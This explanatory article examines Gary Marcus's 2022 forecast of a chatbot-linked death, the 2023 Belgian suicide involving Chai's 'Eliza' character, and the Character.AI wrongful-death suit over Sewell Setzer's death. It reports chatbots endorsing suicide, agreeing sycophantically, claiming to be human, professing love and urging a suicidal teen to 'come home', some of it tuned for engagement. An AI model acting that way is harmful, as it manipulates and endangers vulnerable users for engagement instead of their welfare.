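# Gary Marcus's 2022 prediction of the first chatbot-linked death

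## What Marcus predicted, and why

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a prominent critic of the way technology companies build artificial intelligence. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber acquired, according to *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* in Tech Policy Press. In December 2022, WIRED published his essay "The Dark Risk of Large Language Models", in which he predicted that the first death tied to a chatbot would occur in 2023.

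A large language model, the basis of modern chatbots, is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. Marcus has since said that he wrote the passage in August 2022, for WIRED's list of predictions for 2023. ChatGPT, the general-purpose chatbot that made the technology famous, came out only at the end of November. He therefore had to base his forecast on research systems, older programs and a few companion chatbots, which companies offer as a friend, partner or fictional character.

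### What would count as fulfilment

In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, published in January 2026, Marcus restated his prediction as a first chatbot-related death in 2023, perhaps by suicide, and added that cause had indeed been hard to prove. In an April 2023 post, written after a Belgian man's suicide, he also recalled expecting causality to be murky. He wrote in that post that he "predicted this specific scenario", a stronger claim than his 2026 restatement, which mentions suicide only as a possibility.

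Read literally, the restated prediction requires only that someone die in 2023 and that relatives, investigators, a court filing or the press publicly link the death to a chatbot. The chatbot need not have caused the death. Whether the company behind the chatbot is legally liable is a separate question for the courts.

Two words in the prediction are ambiguous. "First" could mean the first such death to happen or the first to become known, and an earlier death that nobody connected with a chatbot would make the prediction false only in the first sense. "Related" could cover anything from a bereaved partner's belief to a coroner's finding. On the loosest reading, the prediction was fairly safe. Some people in any large population die by suicide each year, whatever software they use, so once enough people talk to chatbots, some of those who die will have talked to one. The prediction coming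 true is therefore weak evidence that Marcus had good reasons for making it.

In his writing from 2022 and 2023, Marcus argued roughly that language models write fluently without understanding people, but users assume they do understand. The programs were also spreading fast with little regulation, so he expected that a bad reply would eventually reach someone vulnerable, even if such replies were rare.

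### Fluent text with no check on it

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did this with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or wise. In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, Marcus described such systems as models of how people use words, not of how the world works. He argued that they are often right because language often mirrors the world. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, gives an example of GPT-3 failing to reflect how the world works. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry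 juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

The most important case for the prediction came from Nabla, a French company working on AI for healthcare. In 2020 an engineer, a doctor and a product manager there tested GPT-3 on six medical uses. As Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire report in *Doctor GPT-3*, these ranged from booking appointments, which they thought the least sensitive, through insurance checks, mental-health support, documentation and medical questions to diagnosis. The model lost track of a patient's available hours, failed to add two insurance charges and missed a blood clot in the lung. In the mental-health trial, a mock patient in distress asked whether to die by suicide, and the model's reply endorsed the idea. A reply in another conversation was harmless, suggesting recycling more to relieve stress.

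Some of this variation came from a setting called temperature, which controls how often the program picks a less likely word. Riera and colleagues got two opposite answers from the same input at a high temperature, but the same answer every time at zero.

Nabla's team published only a handful of conversations and no error rate, so the test shows that such a reply was possible but not how often it would occur. OpenAI's guidelines already listed diagnosing medical or psychiatric conditions as an unsupported use. The Register, in *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020), pointed out that Nabla had built the software for mock scenarios and did not intend it for production. Marcus's retellings make the test sound somewhat closer to a real service. In Nautilus he wrote of a team that had briefly considered making GPT-3 into an automated suicide counsellor, whereas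 Nabla described a broad trial in which mental-health support was one of six uses. The reply itself is the same in both versions.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, also cites the exchange, as an example of material harm from poor information, a risk it classes as already observed. The report also notes, as Marcus's argument does not, that an accurate answer can be dangerous, for instance when a suicidal person asks for information and gets it without any mention of a helpline.

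Marcus went beyond calling GPT-3 unreliable and argued that there was no way to build in a check against replies that encourage suicide. On a Carnegie Council podcast, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he contrasted GPT-3 with a database, where a programmer can filter out every entry of a given kind. He reasoned that programmers could not filter GPT-3's replies that way because it had no readable internal record of what its sentences meant. He still said that trustworthy automated counsellors would be a boon to countries with too few clinicians.

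The claim that no check was possible now looks too strong. Developers can steer replies, for example by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose or style. Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, asked several general assistants about a suicidal friend in spring 2023 and again in summer 2024. The later replies were fuller and more accurate, and featured the American crisis line more prominently. This shows that replies on this subject could improve, but it is weak evidence about long conversations with someone in crisis, because the exchanges were only five to seven messages long and concerned a third person.

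Older, hand-written programs were also less safe than the comparison with GPT-3 suggests. *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) describes Woebot, a counselling program that moved users mostly through fixed choices. When a user typed in an intention to commit suicide as one of their negative thoughts, the program cheerfully replied that all the thoughts were great to work on. This counts against Riera and colleagues' view that a rule-based system could produce nothing harmful because its designers control every reply.

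### The ELIZA effect

People tend to credit conversational programs with understanding and feeling. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum 1966) explains that the program scanned each typed sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence and rules for reassembling it, so any sentence that began with "I am" could come back as "How long have you been" followed by the rest of the user's words. If the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

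Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist who hears about a boat trip can ask the patient to talk about boats without seeming ignorant of them. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum noted that this assumption comes from the speaker and maintains the speaker's sense of being heard. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, and never set out to invent a chatbot.

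The strength of people's reactions to ELIZA alarmed its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, in Smithsonian magazine, retells his story of the secretary who, when she first tried the program, asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. In 1976 he wrote that brief contact with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He came to think computerised psychotherapy was obscene. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, answered that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people. The disagreement has largely persisted, and it depends on whether such programs do cure people, which neither man could settle.

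Marcus and Davis called this tendency the "Gullibility Gap". In his June 2022 post *Nonsense on Stilts*, Marcus applied the term to Blake Lemoine, a Google employee who had come to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine's job had been to study the system's safety, so technical knowledge evidently doesn't always protect people from the tendency. Fortune (2022) quoted Marcus's reply that the language of such systems "doesn't actually mean anything at all".

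Philosophers have disputed that last claim. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbot text has its ordinary meaning, and that this is part of the problem, because the plain meaning of some ChatGPT replies encourages users to misunderstand what the program is. If that is right, Marcus's argument is no weaker, because it depends on people taking the replies at face value and doesn't require a theory of meaning.

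The ELIZA stories are only anecdotal evidence that people would act on what a machine told them. The study by Bickmore and colleagues is more useful. They had 54 adults put medical problems to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in their own words and then state what they would do. The participants completed 168 of 394 tasks. An internist and a pharmacist judged that 49 of the resulting actions could have caused some harm and that 27 could have caused death. However, the judges scored the worst case, the researchers had written the set scenarios so that mistakes would matter, nobody came to harm, and the assistants were not large language models. When asked whether they had been dealing with a person or a computer, the participants gave a median answer of "definitely a computer", and they did not feel especially well understood. This bears on Marcus's reasoning because it suggests that people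 can follow bad advice from a machine while knowing that it is a machine, and that the ELIZA effect probably matters more for attachment than for obedience.

### Fast spread and few rules

By 2022, the companion chatbot Replika, made by the company Luka, already had many users. *Replika in the Metaverse* puts the number at more than 10 million. Luka marketed the app as an empathetic friend and also positioned it as support for people who were depressed, suicidal or isolated.

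Reports of trouble with chatbots predate Marcus's essay, though they vary in quality. In Nautilus he mentioned Replika's false claims about vaccines and the origin of COVID-19. Campbell and colleagues state that in 2020, minutes into a conversation, Replika advised a user to die by suicide. Their claim deserves some caution because they report it second-hand in a single sentence, don't say who the user was or what happened next, and wrongly link the chatbot in the Belgian case to Weizenbaum in the same paragraph. A more serious case became widely known only in July 2023, when British prosecutors told a court that a Replika chatbot had bolstered Jaswant Singh Chail. Police had arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow and a plan to kill the Queen. Nobody died, but the case shows that a chatbot-related death need not be a suicide.

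*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* collects studies of user forums that have since found Replika users describing encouragement of self-harm and signs of emotional dependence. Forum posts cannot show how common these experiences are. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, student users of Replika commonly reported less anxiety and a feeling of social support, though this evidence is also self-reported.

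Marcus had a strong case on regulation. OpenAI's own guidance was what restrained medical use of GPT-3 in 2020, and Nabla's team acknowledged it but ran their test anyway. Cost was not a great barrier either. In Scientific American, Marcus put the price of a custom-trained model at under $500,000 and expected it to fall. The speed of adoption was still a guess in August 2022, but the guess held up when ChatGPT drew 100 million downloads within a few months, by Smithsonian magazine's count.

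### From a bad reply to a death

The last part of the argument is partly that even rare failures become likely with enough use. If a dangerous reply turns up with probability *p* in each conversation with a person at risk, the chance of at least one in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in 100,000. The chance is about 63% after 100,000 conversations and above 99% after 500,000. As long as use keeps growing, making replies safer delays a dangerous reply but doesn't rule it out. The DeepMind report even suggests that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it.

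But the formula gives only the number of replies. For a reply to lead to a death, the person has to take it seriously and act on it before anyone else steps in. Neither Nabla's mock patient nor the ELIZA stories show how often that happens, and Marcus had no data on it in 2022.

Later work also questions whether the harm comes from a single bad reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (April 2026) describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with one tipping point. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) finds harm in the pattern of exchanges, even though each reply looked warm and appropriate on its own. If these papers are right, a filter that catches every shocking sentence would still miss much of the danger, and the arithmetic above counts the wrong thing. Marcus partly anticipated this in April 2023, when he listed the intimacy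 that people develop with chatbots among his reasons for concern.

The prediction rests mainly on how many people would use chatbots. Among a hundred million users, a linked death was likely even if most replies were good, because only a public connection was needed. Even a badly behaved chatbot might have got through 2023 without one if it had only a few thousand users. The further claim that chatbots would contribute to such deaths depends on how conversation affects a vulnerable person, and the evidence available in 2022 was most limited on that point.

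## The Belgian death of 2023

The first death to test the prediction became public on 28 March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper La Libre published *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). The article reported that a health researcher in his thirties, with a wife and two young children, had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot. La Libre used the pseudonyms Pierre for him and Claire for his widow. The newspaper interviewed Claire and her parents for about two hours and read the conversations, which the family had found on Pierre's computer and phone after his death.

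### Six weeks with "Eliza"

According to Claire, the trouble began about two years earlier. Pierre's employer had encouraged him to start a doctorate, but his latest results disappointed him and he set the thesis aside. He began to read about climate change and became obsessed with it. He withdrew from his family, became very religious and came to think that only technology and artificial intelligence could prevent a disaster. About a year before his death, well before he found the chatbot, Claire pressed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or prescribe treatment.

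The chatbot was Eliza, a character on the app Chai. Its conversations with Pierre started with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. According to La Libre, the replies almost always went along with his reasoning and never contradicted him. Later, when he worried about what would happen to his wife and children, the chatbot replied that they were dead. It also wrote that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. In the last exchange, he said he had been suicidal before, after what he took for a sign from the chatbot. It asked whether he still wanted to join it and did not direct him to help.

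Claire was convinced that without the chatbot her husband would still be alive, and a psychiatrist Pierre had seen from time to time felt the same. Both knew him, which gives their opinion some weight, but neither could know what he would have done without those six weeks with the chatbot. The earlier crisis can support either side, because it shows that Pierre could become seriously unwell without a chatbot and that he had come through such a period before.

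### How Chai made its chatbot engaging

Some of the coverage wrongly named ChatGPT, which had no part in the case. The Brussels Times put ChatGPT in its headline, though the article correctly named the model as GPT-J, and La Libre's introduction referred to "ChatGPT technology". Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* (2023) correctly identified the model. GPT-J has six billion parameters, and the research group EleutherAI had released it for anyone to use and adapt.

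Chai Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California, had adapted it for companionship. Users of its app could talk to existing characters or make their own. *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023) explains that users made a character by writing an opening message, some facts for it to remember and a prompt that set the scene. Chai's default character was called Eliza, but Vice (*'He Would Still Be Here'*, 2023) found several user-made characters also called Eliza, so the name alone doesn't show which one Pierre chose.

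*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai produced its chatbots' replies. The company first fine-tuned GPT-J on literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. It then trained a second, much smaller model to estimate how engaging a reply was, using labels that came mostly from users' behaviour. In the version that retained users best, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards and did not ask the app for a different reply. Whenever a user sent a message, GPT-J produced four candidate replies, and the app showed the one the smaller model scored highest.

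This selection lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. In a trial on new users, it also raised the share still using the app after 30 days by about 30% compared with GPT-J alone. Chai's score did not measure the user's welfare, so a person in crisis who wrote to the app all night would have counted as a success.

It is unclear whether Pierre used a version with this selection step, but Chai's founders did not dispute the general aim. One of them, Thomas Rialan, told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model for the death, because the optimisation towards being "more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

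### The newspaper tests and Chai's fix

Two newsrooms tested the app. Reporters at the Flemish newspaper De Standaard set up their own character and posed as a depressed person. A few replies tried to cheer them up, but later ones encouraged suicide, and the app never referred them to a helpline. It did have a filter for sexual content, which users could switch off. The newspaper sent Rialan a screenshot. He answered that Chai meant its bots as friends and had never intended to hurt anyone, and a few days later he sent an image of a new warning.

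The warning was a line of text that appeared under the conversation and pointed to help whenever a user brought up something unsafe. William Beauchamp, Chai's other co-founder, told Vice that the company had worked around the clock to add it. When Motherboard, Vice's technology section, tested the app, the chatbot still gave harmful information about suicide. The article is inconsistent about how much prompting this took, describing very little in one place and an explicit request for help with dying in another.

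Like Nabla's trial of GPT-3 in 2020, these tests show that such replies were possible but not how common they were. The reporters were looking for bad replies, and De Standaard had written its own character. The tests are better evidence about Chai's precautions. The company added a warning within days of hearing about the problem, which suggests that nobody had made it a priority before. Dewitte similarly complains in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that companies across the industry patch risks case by case, once the press or a regulator applies pressure.

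Pierre Dewitte, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, and Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics of AI, filed the complaint of April 2023 with Belgium's data protection authority. De Ketelaere had put Claire's family in touch with La Libre. A second complaint, to the consumer-safety authorities, followed in June. *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) asserts that the chatbot contributed to a suicide by encouraging suicidal thoughts, but its only evidence for this is the newspaper reports. The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024) reported that Belgian authorities had opened an investigation into Chai in July 2024. The article calls the dead man Dutch, unlike the Belgian reports. The complaints concern privacy and product safety, so a finding against Chai would not settle whether its chatbot caused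 the death.

### Disagreement over the cause

Tim Verheyden, who covers technology and society for the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, thought the press was oversimplifying the story. VRT and the magazine Knack had known of the death for weeks before La Libre published. While preparing for an interview with Claire, VRT asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have been psychotic, or was taking medication that could affect his behaviour. The intermediary dismissed these questions as intrusive and sensational, and the interview did not go ahead. Verheyden added that La Libre had printed only a small part of six weeks of conversation. He wrote that the excerpt showed, at most, that the chatbot had not stopped Pierre, and he wondered whether people should expect a chatbot to do that.

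VRT's questions were reasonable. La Libre's report partly answers the first by describing the earlier crisis, but it doesn't settle the other two, which matter because Pierre apparently believed that the chatbot had sent him a sign. But Verheyden's reading of the excerpt seems too mild, because the chatbot not only failed to stop a suicidal man but also asked him whether he still wanted to join it.

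In a post of April 2023, Marcus accepted that nobody could fully establish the cause, because deaths like this one generally have several. He wrote that the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible, as Pierre had clearly been vulnerable already. But he argued that its last replies were incompetent, because any competent professional would have recognised the imminent risk and urged immediate care. (Marcus described the exchanges as lasting months, but La Libre reported six weeks.)

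That is a demanding standard for an app that, as Vice pointed out, Chai did not market for mental health. But a lower standard gives much the same result, because most people with no training would have tried to get Pierre help.

Marcus expected more such incidents, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands", but thought that misinformation, cybercrime and disruption to employment would probably do more harm to society than bad medical and psychiatric advice.

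One reader who agreed with the post overall asked what this chatbot had done that Goethe had not done with his 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which allegedly set off a wave of suicides. The reader accepted that chatbots needed safeguards but wanted a theory of how they influence people. The reader also asked why chatbots should be a new kind of threat when plays, films and novels also move people who know the characters aren't real.

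Marcus had answered a cruder version of this objection in the post itself, saying that every life matters, and that so do scale and the intimacy people develop with chatbots. Scale doesn't really separate the two cases, because a successful novel also reaches millions. Intimacy separates them better, although readers can become attached to characters too. The clearest difference is that a chatbot responds. Goethe's text was the same for every reader, and he could not know that a particular reader was in danger. Pierre told the chatbot that he was suicidal, and its next message responded to that. This gives a chatbot more scope than a book to do harm, but also an opportunity to help that a book doesn't have.

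### Incompetence or design

Marcus blamed the chatbot's incompetence and did not discuss in his post how Chai selected its replies. A chatbot built to hold people's attention is a different problem from one that merely understands nothing, even though both may write the same sentence. The replies should vary from helpful to dreadful if incompetence was the main cause, and be consistently flattering and affectionate if the main cause was design for engagement.

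The logs La Libre saw mostly fit the explanation that the chatbot was designed to keep users on the app. Its replies agreed with Pierre almost systematically, expressed something like jealousy of his wife and promised to stay with him forever. Incompetence better explains De Standaard's test, in which the character swung from cheering the reporters up to encouraging suicide. The chatbot's remark that Pierre's wife and children were dead also looks more like a blunder than a way of keeping him on the app. Some of the romantic language could have come from the novels in the training data rather than from the scoring model.

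De Ketelaere gave a third explanation when Lovens (2023) interviewed her about the logs for La Libre, in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*. She at first suspected that a person was typing some of the replies. She then learned that Chai's rules forbade this, but that character creators could import human dialogue and choose traits such as jealous, controlling or loving. She concluded that these creators were manipulating users for fun. Parts of her account are doubtful. She placed the platform in the "dark web", although Apple and Google offered Chai in their app stores. She also said that a chatbot does not remember earlier conversations, but according to the complaint she signed in April, Chai's chatbots did. Her most useful observation is that when the word suicide came up, the conversation carried on as if nothing had happened.

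A second paper from the company, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), suggests why. The researchers tested five versions of the chatbot to see whether safer replies would drive users away. They filtered the training data with a moderation tool, listing hate, sex and violence as categories but not self-harm. They measured safety with a program that detects toxic language. A warm reply that went along with a user's suicide plan could have passed both checks.

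Chai's own figures also suggest that it may not have had to choose between safety and engagement. Training on all of the users' suggested edits to replies raised 30-day retention by 27.6% over the baseline, compared with 20.6% when Chai kept only the edits that passed the filter. But retention rose most, by 34.5%, when Chai trained the model on every edit and added a moderation layer.

The chatbot's design explains the tone of its replies better than incompetence does, though incompetence explains why it did not change course when Pierre talked of dying. The underlying technology made neither the tone nor this failure inevitable. The general assistants that Campbell and colleagues tested in spring 2023 already mentioned crisis lines.

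### What the timing can show

Pierre died after six weeks of heavy use, and it is tempting to treat the timing as evidence in itself. A base rate, meaning how often an event happens in a population anyway, shows why this is a mistake. The World Health Organization put the worldwide suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, down from 9.0 in 2019, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Beauchamp told Vice that Chai had 5 million users. At a rate of 9 per 100,000, and supposing that the app had no effect on anyone, the expected number of suicides among them is

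5,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 450 a year,

or 450 × 6/52 ≈ 52 in any six weeks.

These numbers are rough. The user count comes from the company and may include people who opened the app once and never returned. The "millions" of daily users cited by Irvine and colleagues is also a company figure. Chai's users were not a random sample of humanity either. Suicide rates differ by age, sex and region, and an app that offers friendship may attract people who are lonelier and more at risk than average. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives a rate of 10.1 per 100,000 for Europe. Finally, few users can have talked to a chatbot as intensely as Pierre did. If only one in a hundred did, the same calculation gives four or five suicides a year among them, which is still enough for a case like his to occur by chance.

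If the app raised its users' risk by a tenth, the expected number of deaths in six weeks would rise from 52 to about 57. Chance alone makes a count of this size vary by about seven in either direction, so the increase would be hard to detect even with the figures. Only one death in eleven would be an extra one, and the timing would not show which. A protective effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

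For this reason, the logs are much better evidence than the timing. They show that Pierre's conversations were about dying, when they could have been about anything if his use of Chai had been a coincidence. The chatbot had also become part of his reason for dying, since he hoped that he would join it and that it would save the planet. Some contribution from the chatbot is therefore plausible, and probably more likely than pure coincidence.

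The logs still can't prove that the chatbot deepened Pierre's crisis, because a man already set on dying might have led an agreeable chatbot into the same conversations. An investigator would want to read all six weeks in order, to see who first raised each idea and whether Pierre's intentions hardened after particular replies. La Libre's account suggests that Pierre introduced the idea of a sacrifice and the chatbot took it up.

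### Whether the forecast came true in 2023

The prediction came true if it requires only a public link between a death and a chatbot. Claire would not give the date of her husband Pierre's death, but La Libre wrote in late March that she had been a widow for a few weeks, so he almost certainly died in 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* dates the death to 27 March, the day before the article appeared, but that cannot be right because VRT had known about it for weeks. If Pierre died slightly earlier than La Libre implies, and so before 2023, a death in Colorado in November 2023, which became public later, would still meet the condition.

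The stricter reading of the prediction requires that the chatbot helped to cause the death, which remains unproved. Marcus still counted the prediction as fulfilled in his January 2026 post, adding that the facts "did not reflect well on the bot", which seems fair. Pierre's death was the first to become widely known, but given the base rates above, other users of companion apps had very probably died by suicide before him.

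It was therefore easy to predict that some users would die. It was less certain that a family would find the conversations, blame the chatbot and tell a newspaper. Pierre's case became public partly because of ChatGPT, which he had not used. Claire's father saw De Ketelaere discussing its sudden rise on VRT and wrote to her about his son-in-law.

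## Deaths linked to companion chatbots at Character.AI and Meta

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after ten months of conversation with characters on the companion app Character.AI. His death came two months too late to fulfil Marcus's prediction, but it is relevant to his reasoning. Unlike the Belgian case, it led to a wrongful-death suit, a civil claim that a defendant's fault caused a person's death.

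### Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys character

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind the app, in November 2021. They had worked at Google on LaMDA, the chatbot that Lemoine later came to believe was sentient. Much of the public account of Setzer's last year comes from a complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, which the judge summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). At that stage, a judge must treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so the details below are allegations that no court has tested.

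Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to such a program's text. Marcus made much the same point a year later about the Gullibility Gap. According to Garcia, Character.AI's characters stammered, typed "Uhm" and displayed the moving dots that show someone is typing. Many replied that they were real people when asked. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

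Setzer downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He talked to many characters, including one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to ones from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the exchanges were sexual. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character and felt he had fallen in love with it. He spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and blamed social media for his troubles. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told the character that he would come home to her, and the character urged him to do so. He died soon afterwards.

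This last exchange is harder to interpret than Pierre's in Belgium, where the chatbot asked whether he still wanted to join it just after he had spoken of suicide. Any fictional lover might say "Come home," and someone who saw only those lines could take them for romance. But Setzer had confided suicidal thoughts to the character before, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), and it never de-escalated. The failure therefore lay more in months of replies that stayed in role than in one sentence.

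In an earlier exchange, Setzer had promised the character that he would keep living and try to get back to her, so the attachment may also have given him a reason to stay alive for a time. This hardly clears the company, because it shows how much he depended on a program that could not understand what he meant by the promise.

Setzer's decline after April 2023 fits his mother's account, but it also fits the possibility that he was becoming depressed and withdrew into an app that was always available. To distinguish between them, an expert would need to compare when his symptoms began with when he started using the app heavily, and read the conversations from the months in between.

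### What Character.AI changed

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google on 22 October 2024. Her original complaint, Garcia (2024), alleged strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Garcia (2025) objected to a memory feature that she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

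Character.AI removed the Daenerys character and several related ones. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for users under 18, with filters on what they could write and receive, a notice after an hour of continuous use, and clearer reminders that the characters were not real people. From 25 November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

Like Chai, the company made its changes after a death had become public. The final step is the most informative because the company had almost a year to see how well its model for teenagers worked and still chose to give up those conversations. Doubts about the filters may explain that decision, but so may fear of further lawsuits. An age limit also doesn't protect adults such as Pierre.

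Character.AI's moderation of user-made characters was also weak. Several months after Setzer's death, Garcia told her lawyer, Meetali Jain, that the platform now had chatbots of her son. Jain logged in and found several. One told her, in a voice she called "eerily similar" to Setzer's, that it missed his family.

### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit. In an order signed on 20 May 2025 and filed the next day, Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer rather than his mother, who was not present.

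One question was whether Character.AI is a product. Under strict product liability, a person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless, which makes a case much easier to win. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, the prevailing theory about software according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). Courts have also generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. One court rejected a mother's product liability claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas.

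Conway relied on a Florida case in which a person hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft blamed its app for distracting the driver. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any message in it. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She classed the lack of age checks and reporting tools, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms as design, and the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content.

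The line between design and expression is easy to draw for age checks but much harder to draw for the way a chatbot talks. A company can design a chatbot to write "uhm," but the word is also expression. A loving reply is likewise both if the company trains its model to write whatever keeps people talking, as Chai did. In *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Morrison Foerster expects plaintiffs' lawyers to keep pushing to extend this kind of liability, and later courts will probably have to decide whether a chatbot's manner counts as design or expression.

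The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, barred the whole suit, even if Garcia could prove that the chatbot had caused her son's death. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media without saying how they were alike.

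Conway looked for guidance to a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves the choice to an AI tool. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, which is narrower than holding that it is not speech.

Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the court's analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticises the ruling. They have a point, since an interactive story can express something even if nobody wrote each line in advance. But the older cases mostly involved works whose makers had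 chosen the words, and nobody at Character Technologies chose the messages that Setzer received. Protecting the characters' words would also not obviously excuse the company from checking its users' ages.

The negligence claim required a further step, because people in Florida ordinarily have no legal duty to prevent the suicide of someone who isn't in their custody. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son. Conway relied instead on a general rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others, and can control it, must take precautions. The suit repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, and cited warnings inside Google. Marcus's forecast matters here whether or not it was well reasoned, because it is harder for a company to call a danger unforeseeable after a critic has predicted it in a national magazine.

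Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the model, supplied the computing power and known of the defects. Futurism reported that a Google spokesperson replied that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app.

None of these rulings decides what caused Setzer's death. When Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", she was assuming that Garcia's allegations were true in order to decide whether the law would then offer a remedy. At a trial, Garcia would have had to prove that the defects existed and caused her son's death. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope".

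### Settlement and bankruptcy

On 7 January 2026, Garcia, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the lawsuit before it reached a jury. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February the settlement was still pending, and Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records a dispute over whether a Florida law firm was owed a share of it. By July, Character.AI had told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had reached a "comprehensive settlement" of the families' claims over alleged injuries to minors.

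The parties did not disclose the financial terms. Even a large payment would not show that the claims were strong, because companies also settle weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The settlement left cause and liability undecided, and Conway never had to return to the question of speech.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. The company had more than $50 million in debt and planned an auction with a baseline bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

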